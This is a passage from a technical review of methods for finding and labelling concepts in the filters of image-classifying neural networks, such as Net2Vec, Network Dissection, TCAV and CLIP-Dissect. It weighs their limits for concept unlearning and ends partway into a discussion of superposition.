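Part of the gain in segmentation may come from the threshold. It leaves each filter's mask covering only 0.5% of positions, so a single filter cannot outline a concept that covers much more than that. Broden's eleven colours together cover nearly all the pixels, so each covers about 9% on average. Even if every pixel in a filter's mask had the right colour, the IoU could not be much above 0.5/9, or 0.06. A combination of filters can cover a larger area, whether or not the network itself combines them. The classification results are better evidence for the combined-filter view, because that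 task uses no threshold and the learned weights did at least as well as a single filter for 88.1% of concepts in conv5.

The number of filters a concept needs depends on the task and the type of concept. In conv5, segmentation worked best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Colours may need more filters because it takes many small masks to cover their area. In classification, most categories stopped improving by about 50 filters, though scenes came close to their best with around 15. These figures are averages over categories, and single concepts can differ.

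For parts and materials, segmentation worsened when more than 8 filters were available. In principle, extra filters should do no harm, since training could set their weights to zero. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that having more weights to adjust makes training less stable and more likely to end at a poor solution. The best value of F therefore depends partly on the training procedure and is not a reliable count of the filters in which the network stores a concept.

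Fong and Vedaldi also applied Net2Vec to VGG16, GoogLeNet and five self-supervised versions of AlexNet. Learned weights improved on single filters by a factor of two to four in the networks trained with labels and by a factor of five to six in the self-supervised ones. Fong and Vedaldi infer that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more filters. Bau and colleagues found few object detectors in such networks, but if Fong and Vedaldi are right, a concept without a detector may still be present in a combination of filters. However, the ratio could also be large because the single filters were so poor, and it does not show that the combinations were as good as those in networks trained with labels.

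### Where the learned weights do worse

In segmentation, a single filter beat the learned weights for about 8% of concepts in conv1 and 24% in conv5. These concepts were mostly hard to learn for other reasons, so the result gives little support to the single-filter view.

Many of the failures involved concepts with only 10 to 100 training images. Choosing the best of 256 filters requires little data, but learning 256 separate weights can easily overfit a few dozen images. Other failures involved very small objects, which covered less than 1% of the image on average. A conv5 map has 169 positions, so 1% of the image corresponds to fewer than two positions. The maps become coarser with depth, which is consistent with the increase in failures from conv1 to conv5.

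Scarce data explains the classification failures too. Of the 133 concepts that failed in conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. For rare concepts, Net2Vec cannot show whether one filter or several carry the information. This limits its use for unlearning, since the concepts to be removed may well be rare.

### Filters that serve several concepts

To see whether filters specialise, Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each filter was best for. About 15% of conv1's filters were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and about 15% for at least 30 in classification. The average conv1 filter was best for 10.7 concepts in segmentation and 18.6 in classification (which implies that their AlexNet has 64 conv1 filters, fewer than the original 96). In almost every layer, a substantial share of filters were not the best for any concept.

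Some filters must be the best match for several concepts, because the count assigns each of the 682 concepts to one of only 64 filters, even when the match is poor. A filter that is never the best match may still be important, because it could be second-best for many concepts. However, the counts do show that the concepts are very unevenly distributed over the filters.

Filter 66 in conv5, for example, responds to the torsos of farm animals and outlines sheep, horses and cows. Broden labels these as three concepts, but one could also say that the filter encodes a single concept, "farm animal's torso", for which Broden has no label. Fong and Vedaldi allow for this when they say that the things a filter responds to often share a hidden concept, which people may or may not be able to interpret. On either description, an engineer who switched off filter 66 to remove "horse" could expect the network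 to handle sheep and cows worse too.

### Images that a single filter misses

A pooled IoU does not show how a filter performs on individual images. When Fong and Vedaldi scored each image separately, the best filter for a concept got an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because none of its activations reached the threshold. The missed pixels lower the pooled score by enlarging its denominator, so their statement that the score ignores such images is not strictly correct. But a filter that misses half the dogs completely can get the same pooled score as one that outlines half of every dog.

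This difference matters for unlearning. If the "dog" filter stays below its threshold on many pictures of dogs, switching it off changes little for those pictures, and whatever the network used to recognise those dogs is still there. The strict threshold exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a filter below it may still be moderately active and pass information to the next layer.

Fong and Vedaldi also propose a fairer way to illustrate what a filter or a combination of filters has learned. They rank all images that score above zero and show one from each tenth of the ranking, whereas researchers usually show only the images with the strongest activations. For "dog" and "airplane", the learned weights produced informative masks for most of these images, even near the bottom of the ranking, while the best single filter produced recognisable masks only near the top.

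### How much of a concept belongs to one filter?

A filter that outlines a concept well on its own tends to get a large weight in the combination. Fong and Vedaldi set negative weights to zero and tested whether the resulting weights correlate with the filters' individual IoU scores for the same concept. The correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.01) for 47.33% of concepts in conv1, 69.12% in conv2, 81.14% in conv3, 79.13% in conv4 and 82.47% in conv5.

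These percentages count concepts and don't measure how strong the correlations are. A correlation of about 0.16 is significant at this level with 256 filters, but conv1 has only 64, so a correlation there has to reach about 0.32, which could partly explain its lower percentage. Still, Network Dissection's scores give a rough idea of which filters a combination will rely on.

Fong and Vedaldi use this link to propose two measures of a filter's share in a concept. The first divides the filter's absolute weight by the sum of all the absolute weights,

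|w_k| / Σ_j |w_j|,

so the shares of all the filters add up to 1. In the three-filter example, the absolute weights add up to 3.3, which gives the fur filter 24%, the muzzle filter 33% and the wool filter 42%. The filter with the largest share is the one that is inactive on dogs. Its role is to keep sheep out of the mask, so if an engineer switched it off in order to remove "dog", the combination would find the dog just as before and would include the sheep too. The sign of a weight therefore matters as much as its size.

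The second measure divides the IoU of the best single filter by the IoU of the full combination. If the best filter scores 0.12 and the combination 0.30, the share is 0.4. This measure reflects performance directly, but it doesn't divide a concept into portions. Two filters with identical masks would get the same share, and the ratio exceeds 1 whenever the single filter scores higher than the combination. Both measures describe a read-out that Fong and Vedaldi fitted from outside the network, so a large share does not establish that the network stores the concept in that filter.

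### Concept vectors as a map of similarity

Each concept vector has one entry per filter, so it can also serve as an embedding, a set of coordinates that places similar concepts close together. Fong and Vedaldi scale the vectors to length 1 and compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. These are some of the nearest neighbours in conv5.

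| Concept | Nearest in segmentation | Nearest in classification |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73), muzzle (0.73) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65), tail (0.52) |
| House | building (0.77), henhouse (0.62), balcony (0.56) | path (0.56), dacha (0.54), hovel (0.54) |
| Wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66), carriage (0.54) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53), bicycle (0.52) |
| Bedroom | no pixel labels | headboard (0.90), bed (0.85), pillow (0.84) |

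Segmentation vectors tend to group objects of a similar kind, while classification vectors group things that belong together, such as an object and its parts. The training data may explain the difference. The segmentation vectors for "dog" and "cat" only have to separate an animal from its surroundings, and mostly the same filters can do that for both. In classification, an image with a muzzle usually contains the animal it belongs to, so the classifiers for the muzzle and the animal are trained on many of the same images.

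The high similarities suggest that unlearning one concept may affect others. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.81 point in nearly the same direction, so a change to the network that acts on the "dog" vector is likely to affect "cat" as well. The other concepts at risk depend on the vector. For example, the classification vector for "bedroom" is almost the same as the one for "headboard".

Fong and Vedaldi also add and subtract concept vectors, as researchers had done with word vectors. The concept closest to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" is "sky". "Grass" minus "green" gives "earth", followed by "path" and "brown", and "tree" minus "wood" gives "plant" and "flower". The matches are weak. "Sky" has a cosine of only 0.17 with the computed vector (an angle of about 80 degrees), and the closest of several hundred random vectors in 256 dimensions would typically be about as near. The result is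 still interesting because the nearest concept is the one a person would expect. But the paper reports only four such sums, so it is hard to say how often the arithmetic works.

Embeddings can also be used to compare whole networks by checking whether they place the same concepts close together. Fong and Vedaldi did this for 501 concepts and included two references not derived from images, the dictionary-like database WordNet and the word vectors of Word2Vec. The classification vectors matched both more closely than the segmentation vectors did. Fong and Vedaldi say the main limitation of their method is that it is linear, since a weighted sum cannot find a concept that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

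### Testing whether the output depends on the concept

At about the same time, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a related method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV also represents a concept by a vector in a layer's activations, but unlike Net2Vec, it then measures how the network's output responds to that vector.

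A user collects images of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. In one test, 30 images per concept were enough. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them. For a convolutional layer, this vector has an entry for every filter at every position. That makes 43,264 entries in AlexNet's conv5, whereas Net2Vec has only one weight per filter.

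To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", TCAV computes how the zebra score h would change if the activations moved a tiny step in the direction of v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. It counts only the sign, so a tiny effect in every image gives the same score as a large one.

Any two sets of images will produce some vector, even if the "concept" set is random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

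Kim et al. tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate how much each relied on the picture and how much on a caption. They wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relies on captions should do badly. The results indicated that all four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, but that some relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. Fifty people tried to make the same judgement from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction, and were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

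In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV showed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also showed that the concept "female" mattered for "apron", an association that someone might want to remove. A medical example is even closer to unlearning. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade influenced the network's "mild" predictions. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance when predicting "mild". TCAV can identify the concept to change but can't change how the model uses it.

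### One vector per image

TCAV and Net2Vec both assume that one vector per layer is enough to represent a concept. Mikriukov and colleagues question this. If a network represents nearby cars differently from distant ones, a vector fitted to all cars averages the two and may hide the difference. They therefore fit a separate vector, called a local concept embedding, for every image and study how each concept's vectors are distributed.

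The procedure stays close to Net2Vec's segmentation task and keeps its loss, but it uses the activations without thresholding them and resizes both the activation maps and the labelled masks to 100 × 100 pixels. Three of the six networks were convolutional (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and YOLOv5) and three were based on transformers (ViT, SWIN and DETR). Most of the images came from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, from which Mikriukov and colleagues took 19 concepts for people, vehicles and animals.

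In a test on 950 images, the average IoU was between 0.55 and 0.77 in every layer tested except the first three in SWIN, where it was 0.02, 0.41 and 0.35. These scores are high because each vector only had to outline the object in the image it was fitted to. They show how well a weighted sum can do under ideal conditions, and give no reason to expect the same vector to work on a new image.

Vectors for different concepts overlapped considerably. Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors without using their labels, then calculated purity, the share of vectors that belonged to the most common concept in their cluster. Purity is 1 when no cluster mixes concepts. In each network's best layer, it ranged from 0.30 in MobileNetV3 to 0.61 in SWIN on MS COCO, and from 0.38 to 0.72 on the simpler PASCAL VOC images. More than 20% of the vectors' immediate neighbours belonged to a different concept.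 Cars, trucks and buses were often mixed up, partly because of wrong labels in the dataset and partly because "truck" covers vehicles from vans to semi-trailers.

The vectors for a single concept can also form separate clusters. In the two object detectors, YOLOv5 and DETR, the vectors for "car" formed clusters for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had clusters only for nearby and mid-distance cars. An engineer who removes the average vector for "car" should check distant cars separately, because their vectors may point in a different direction. Some of the variation could come from the backgrounds, though, because each vector separates an object from its surroundings in one picture, so two identical cars on different streets can have different vectors.

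Mikriukov and colleagues compared their vectors with Net2Vec and Network Dissection at outlining concepts. Network Dissection's single filters did worst. Net2Vec did better than the average of all the local vectors for a concept, which did about as well as Net2Vec limited to its 16 largest weights. Averages of the local vectors within clusters of similar images matched or slightly exceeded the full Net2Vec. The comparison somewhat favours these cluster averages, because they provide several vectors per concept and the published results use the best match. It may also understate how well the 16-filter version performs, because Mikriukov and colleagues describe setting the other weights to zero, while Fong and Vedaldi refit the weights that remain.

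## The sceptical view: what an overlap score leaves out

Network Dissection labels a filter a bus detector if its IoU with the "bus" labels exceeds 0.04. Sceptics accept the scores but argue that a filter can pass this threshold without being a bus detector in the everyday sense, which is something that responds to most buses and little else. If they are right, an engineer who relies on the label may change a filter that misses most buses and responds to many other things.

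### How the threshold limits the score

Let m be the share of pixels in a filter's mask and p the share that carries the concept's label. The two masks cannot share more pixels than the smaller one contains, and together they cover at least as many as the larger one. Therefore

IoU ≤ min(m, p) / max(m, p).

Network Dissection sets m, the fraction of pixels in a filter's mask, to about 0.005. If a concept covers a larger fraction p of the pixels, its IoU with the mask cannot exceed about 0.005/p. This ceiling falls to 0.04, the cutoff for a detector, at p = 0.125. A filter that responded only to a concept covering 20% of the pixels would score at most 0.025 and would not count as a detector.

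The calculation assumes that the filter is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the scored images. Network Dissection fixes that share over all of Broden, so the filter may be more or less active on the images of one category. If it were active on 1% of those pixels, the ceiling would double and the limit would rise from 12.5% to 25%.

The same arithmetic shows how little overlap a filter needs to reach the cut-off.

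| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | Share of the concept inside the mask at IoU 0.04 | Share of the mask on the concept at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 4.0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | out of reach | out of reach |

At the cut-off, a filter for a small concept is mostly active on other things. A filter for a large concept can be accurate where it is active but misses about 96% of the concept's pixels.

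In defence of the method, the ceiling rules out few concepts, because at most eight non-overlapping concepts can each cover 12.5% of the pixels, and Broden has 584 objects. The threshold is strict on purpose, to bring out specific concepts, but this leaves open what the other 99.5% of the activations respond to.

### Formulas and weaker activations

A filter that responds to several things has no single accurate label. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore replace the single-concept label with a formula that joins concepts by AND, OR and NOT. In the invented example from the section on Network Dissection, the filter's mask had 900,000 pixels and shared 300,000 with dogs and 100,000 with horses. The formula "dog OR horse" includes both overlaps. Since no pixel is both dog and horse, it scores 400,000/2,300,000 = 0.174, slightly more than the 0.167 for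 "dog" alone.

With 1,197 concepts, there are more than 15 billion ways to write a formula of three. Mu and Andreas use beam search, which starts from the best single concepts, joins each to every concept in the dataset, keeps the few formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this can miss the formula with the highest IoU, and presents a search that is certain to find it. A higher IoU does not always mean a better explanation, though. Allowing longer formulas can raise the IoU but never lower it, because the search keeps the shorter formula when no addition helps.

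La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied this approach to the weaker activations. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each filter's nonzero activations into five ranges and looked for the best three-concept formula for each range. The results below are for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, with ADE as the probe dataset. The last column gives the share of the network's predictions that changed when they masked the activations in that range.

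| Activations | Average IoU | Filters with only a default label | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | not reported | 12.9% |

A default label is a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returns for untrained networks. The weakest activations have the highest IoU and the least meaningful labels, because their masks are large and easily overlap with common colours. IoU scores are therefore not comparable between masks of very different sizes.

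In the middle ranges, filters responded to recognisable concepts, and masking these ranges changed about as many predictions as masking the top 0.5%. The strict threshold therefore excludes activity that affects the output. But the results also partly support Bau and colleagues, because masking only the top 0.5%, which lies within the strongest range, changed nearly as many predictions as masking that whole range.

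Some filters respond to related things at every activation level, such as one that responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. But another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Mu and Andreas had judged 31% of units to respond to unrelated concepts at their strongest activations. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 filters over all five ranges, the figure was about 85%. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and a filter with five formulas has more chances to be judged unrelated than a filter with one. Still, a label for the strongest activations may leave out much of what an engineer would disturb by switching the filter off.

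### Misses and false alarms

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked how well single units separate one class of images from all the others. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and compared several measures on conv5 and the two fully connected layers after it, fc6 and fc7.

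Two of these measures made many units look highly selective. Precision is the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class. Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) compares a unit's average activation on a class, μ_A, with its average on everything else, μ_B:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B).

A high CCMAS can be misleading, and 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested in fc7 scored above 0.9. A unit that responded to only one image of a maypole would have a CCMAS of 1 for maypoles, even though it missed every other maypole. One unit in fc7 scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

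A unit in fc6 shows how much a unit's score depends on the measure. Monarch butterflies made up 59 of its 60 strongest images, so its precision was 0.98. But the network had correctly classified 1,241 photographs of monarchs, and a threshold that includes only those 60 images finds 5% of these photographs. The unit's activation was zero for 72 of them.

Lowering the threshold finds more monarchs but also lets in more of the other images. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues used informedness, which is the share of the class above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it. The best unit in the network, another one for monarchs, reached 0.91. They report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarchs, but their other figures imply a slightly lower share. With an informedness of 0.91, at most 9% of the other images can pass, or about 65,000, and only if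 all 1,241 monarchs pass too. Other images would therefore make up at most 98% of those above the threshold.

That figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch. In a test set with equal numbers of monarchs and other images, the same unit and threshold would be right about 95% of the time. The unit therefore carries a lot of information about monarchs, but it would still be a poor target for removing them because it also responds to many other images.

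Gale and colleagues then examined filters that Zhou and colleagues had labelled "bus" using Network Dissection. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes, and counted how many of the 100 images that activated each filter most strongly were of buses.

| Network | Filters labelled "bus" | Highest IoU | Buses in the top 100 of the filter with that IoU | Most buses in any filter's top 100 |
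|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 0.15 (two filters) | 45 and 53 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 0.17 | 27 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 0 | 58 |

The labels are not arbitrary. The filter with 53 buses among its 100 strongest images has a very strong preference for them, since a random 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average. Its average activation was also about ten times as high for buses as for other images. However, the other 47 images came from other classes. Some of these may still contain a bus, in a street scene for example, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. Single labels are unlikely to explain the result for the filter in the bottom row, which had the highest IoU in its network but no buses among its 100 strongest images.

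La Rosa and colleagues report averages consistent with this for the labels Network Dissection gave to filters in ResNet18. Only 14% of a filter's strongly active area lay on the concept it was named after, and the mask covered 15% of the concept's pixels. In 42% of the images that contained the concept, the mask did not overlap the concept at all, similar to the zero scores that Fong and Vedaldi found on many images. These averages include filters below the 0.04 cut-off, and most of the labels were scenes, which cover the whole image and are hard for a small mask to fill.

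Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a reasonable standard would require more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. Bau and colleagues never claimed that their detectors meet this standard, so their scores still stand, but the results do refute the idea that a filter labelled "bus" responds to most buses and to little else.

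### A different dataset, a different label

If Broden had no label for wheelchairs, a wheelchair filter would get a poor label or none. Even a labelled concept can be too rare for any filter to count as its detector. If a concept covers a fraction p of the pixels, and p is below 0.5%, its IoU can be at most p/0.005. That is below the required 0.04 when p is under 0.02%. Broden's object labels come from ADE and Pascal, and *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists 19,733 and 10,103 images for them. Across those images, 0.02% of the pixels is about six whole images. An object that fills a tenth of each picture would therefore have to appear in about 60 pictures before a filter could count as its detector, but Broden includes concepts that appear in only ten.

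Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the dataset by running Network Dissection twice on a ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with ADE and once with Pascal. In both runs, 123 filters passed the cut-off. Of these, 60 received very different labels according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix, which lists all 123.

| Filter | Label with ADE | Label with Pascal |
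|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

ADE has the label "autobus", and two other filters received it, so a missing label cannot explain the result for filter 257. The scores suggest that "tent", which barely passed, is the less reliable label. An engineer using only ADE would have had no reason to connect this filter with buses.

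These filters may respond to both concepts, with each dataset bringing out one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 passed the cut-off for both labels. This does not settle whether they do, because the IoU also depends on how common a concept is. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE's. If a dog fills a tenth of each image that contains one, the highest possible IoU for "dog" is 0.42 in Pascal and 0.10 in ADE. The same filter could pass easily with one dataset and fail with the other.

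The combined-filter view has a similar problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used TCAV's method to learn vectors for the same 32 concepts from each dataset. Most vectors detected their concept well in images from their own dataset, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept averaged below 0.1. For "rock", it was slightly negative, so an engineer who removed one "rock" vector could leave the other almost untouched.

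The pictures also differ. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, though they acknowledge that few datasets have the necessary labels.

They also question whether Broden's concepts are the ones a scene network uses. Using features from a network trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to recognise each concept and scored each classifier by average precision, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes of the Places365 network. "Toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to recognise than "bathroom", which makes it doubtful that the network identifies a bathroom by first identifying its fittings. However, a concept with few training images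 may get a low score even if the network represents it well.

### Labels from an open vocabulary

Later methods are designed to avoid the fixed list of concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. For each image, CLIP-Dissect compares how active a filter is with CLIP's score for how well a word fits the image, then labels the filter with the word that matches best across the images. This requires no concept labels or further training, so a user can add "wheelchair" by typing it.

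*CLIP-Dissect* loses precision about location because it matches words with whole images, whereas Broden's labels mark individual pixels. Airplanes and sky often appear in the same photographs, so it may be hard to tell which of them a filter responds to. *CLIP-Dissect*'s labels also inherit CLIP's mistakes and still depend on which images the user supplies.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes several methods that keep one part of Network Dissection and replace another. Bau and colleagues later replaced the hand-drawn labels with the output of a segmentation model, which keeps the pixel locations but limits the vocabulary to what that model can outline. MILAN trains a network to describe the images that activate a unit most, and DnD gets such descriptions from existing models. The descriptions can be about anything, but they cover only the strongest responses, so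 Agrawal and colleagues' objection about the other cats applies here too.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* drops the threshold. It describes a unit by a weighted sum of concepts that predicts the unit's activation, which avoids the ceiling on IoU and uses moderate activations as well as strong ones. This is the reverse of Net2Vec, which uses a weighted sum of filters to predict one concept.

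### Which scores can recognise a bad label?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores used to judge how well a concept describes a unit. They started with concepts that fit a unit well and altered the labels showing which inputs contain the concept. One test removed a random half of these labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other added labels at random until there were twice as many, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests.

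They illustrate this with six pictures of animals and a unit that is active only for the three pets (two dogs and a cat). If the score is the share of active images that show the concept, "animal" and "pet" both get 1, because every active image shows a pet, which is also an animal. If the score is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit, "dog" and "pet" both get 1, because the unit is active for every dog and every pet. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

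Another test used units whose meaning is already known, such as those in a classifier's output layer, to measure how reliably each score ranks correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 meaning perfect ranking.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% of units | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
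| Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Share of active images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |

IoU was one of only five scores that passed both damage tests, so the sceptics' complaints do not justify replacing it with just any alternative. For example, *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) proposes scoring a label by the share of the concept's pixels that fall inside the filter's mask. This is the formula in the third row of the table, applied to pixels instead of images, so it would tend to favour labels that are too narrow.

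Raters who see only a filter's strongest images are in effect using the score in the bottom row, and would accept "animal" for a filter that responds only to dogs. The agreement that Bau and colleagues found between raters and labels in Network Dissection's human checks therefore cannot rule out labels that are too broad. IoU can rule them out if the dataset has enough labelled examples.

Correlation did better than IoU on known concepts, probably because it uses the full range of activations instead of dividing them into active and inactive. The gap might be larger for Network Dissection itself, because Oikarinen and colleagues chose the best threshold for IoU in each setting, while Network Dissection always uses 0.5%. They also describe their damage tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes may still be unreliable. All 18 scores measure how well a label matches what activates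 a unit, so a label could get a perfect score even if the unit had no effect on later layers.

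## Are individual filters special, or would any direction do?

A layer with 256 filters has 256 axes, one per filter, and infinitely many other directions, each a weighted mixture of filters. If a random mixture matches a concept as well as a single filter does, there is no reason to look for concepts in individual filters, or to expect that switching one off would remove a concept.

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer match some concept, so filters match concepts only because they are directions too. This was the default view after Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of units seemed as meaningful as single units. The second is that few directions match a concept, and filters do because training aligns the filter axes with meaningful factors of the image.

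### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues took the 256 filters of conv5 in AlexNet, trained on Places205, and multiplied their activations f(x) by a random orthogonal matrix Q. Such a matrix rotates the axes without changing any lengths or angles. Each row of Q holds the weights of one mixed filter:

r_j = Σ_k Q_jk · f_k(x).

The squared weights in a row add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/√256, or 1/16. A filter that responds to buses therefore contributes about a sixteenth of its activation to each mixture, where it is added to the contributions of 255 other filters.

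They then ran Network Dissection on the 256 mixtures. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Under the first hypothesis, it should have stayed about the same, even if the concepts changed. They also tried partial rotations Q^α, which turn the axes along the shortest path from no rotation (α = 0) to the full rotation (α = 1). The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times each on AlexNet trained on Places365 and AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors. The Places365 network lost more, which they attribute to its having more to begin with.

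The test also helps explain what Szegedy and colleagues had seen. For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single filter with the best mixture from the rotated layer. The filter was better for most of them, judged both by IoU and by the images that activated it most strongly. For "head", however, the images that most strongly activated the mixture looked highly consistent, even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the filter's. Szegedy and colleagues had no such score, so they could have missed mismatches of this kind.

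Rotation destroys no information, because the transpose Qᵀ reverses it. If g stands for the rest of the network, then

g(Qᵀr) = g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x)),

so a network that works with the rotated activations gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze AlexNet, trained on Places365, up to the pooled output of conv5, then gave the three fully connected layers new random weights and retrained them. The original accuracy was 50.3%. Retraining raised it to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. The near tie is what one would expect, because the first retrained layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and can absorb Qᵀ into its weights.

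A network can therefore lose most of its detectors and still retain everything it learned. If an engineer tries to remove "dog" and then finds no filter with that label, the network may still represent the concept.

### Why favoured axes do not mean one axis per concept

The 80% drop is strong evidence against the first hypothesis. Training probably favours the filter axes because the network replaces negative values with zero in each filter separately, which makes these axes different from every other direction. However, the drop may exaggerate the effect. If a few filters have much larger activations than the rest, they dominate most mixtures, which then tend to receive the same few labels. This would lower the number of unique detectors even if many mixtures still matched a concept.

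A random mixture of filters is also easy to outperform. Suppose a layer has two filters with these invented activations, and we want to find dogs.

| Image patch | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | 0.8 × filter 1 + 0.6 × filter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Cat | 6 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Car | 1 | 6 | 4.4 |

Filter 1 separates pets from cars but not dogs from cats. Filter 2 is more active on cars than on dogs. The mixture in the last column is highest for dogs, so a threshold of 6 selects only dogs.

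With only two filters, a random mixture could come close to these weights by luck. If the layer also has 254 filters unrelated to dogs, the best direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with filter 1, but typically only about 1/16, or 0.06, with a random direction. Filter 1 is then a far better guide to dogs than a random mixture, though a worse one than the best mixture. So Bau and colleagues' finding that filters beat random mixtures is compatible with Fong and Vedaldi's finding that learned mixtures usually match or beat the best filter. The rotation test would have given much the same result if every concept needed three filters, because a random rotation scatters a group of three as thoroughly as it scatters one.

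Net2Vec's classification task cannot settle whether the axes are special. If the weights w read a concept from f(x), the weights Qw read it equally well from the rotated activations, since (Qw) · (Qf(x)) = w · f(x). A classifier that can use every filter would therefore do just as well in principle after a rotation that removes 80% of the detectors. The axes matter only when the classifier is limited to a few filters. Fong and Vedaldi's results favour some alignment between concepts and filters, because about 15 of conv5's 256 filters were nearly enough for scenes. After a random rotation, 15 of the new axes would capture only a small part of most concept directions.

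Training conditions may affect how closely concepts follow the axes. AlexNet had fewer detectors when trained with batch normalisation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, evening out differences in scale, so the network can easily rotate its axes during training. The effect would then resemble that of a random rotation. They present this explanation as an intuition and did not test it. Batch normalisation rescales each filter separately without mixing filters, so at most it makes a rotation easier. It also does not prevent detectors from forming, since ResNet and DenseNet, the two architectures with the most unique detectors, both use it.

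### Superposition

Many filters respond to several things, even if training favours the axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one possible reason, using small artificial networks. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer values than there were features, then reconstruct the list. When many features were present at once, the network gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the others. When features were rare, it stored more of them than it had dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

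Two values can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

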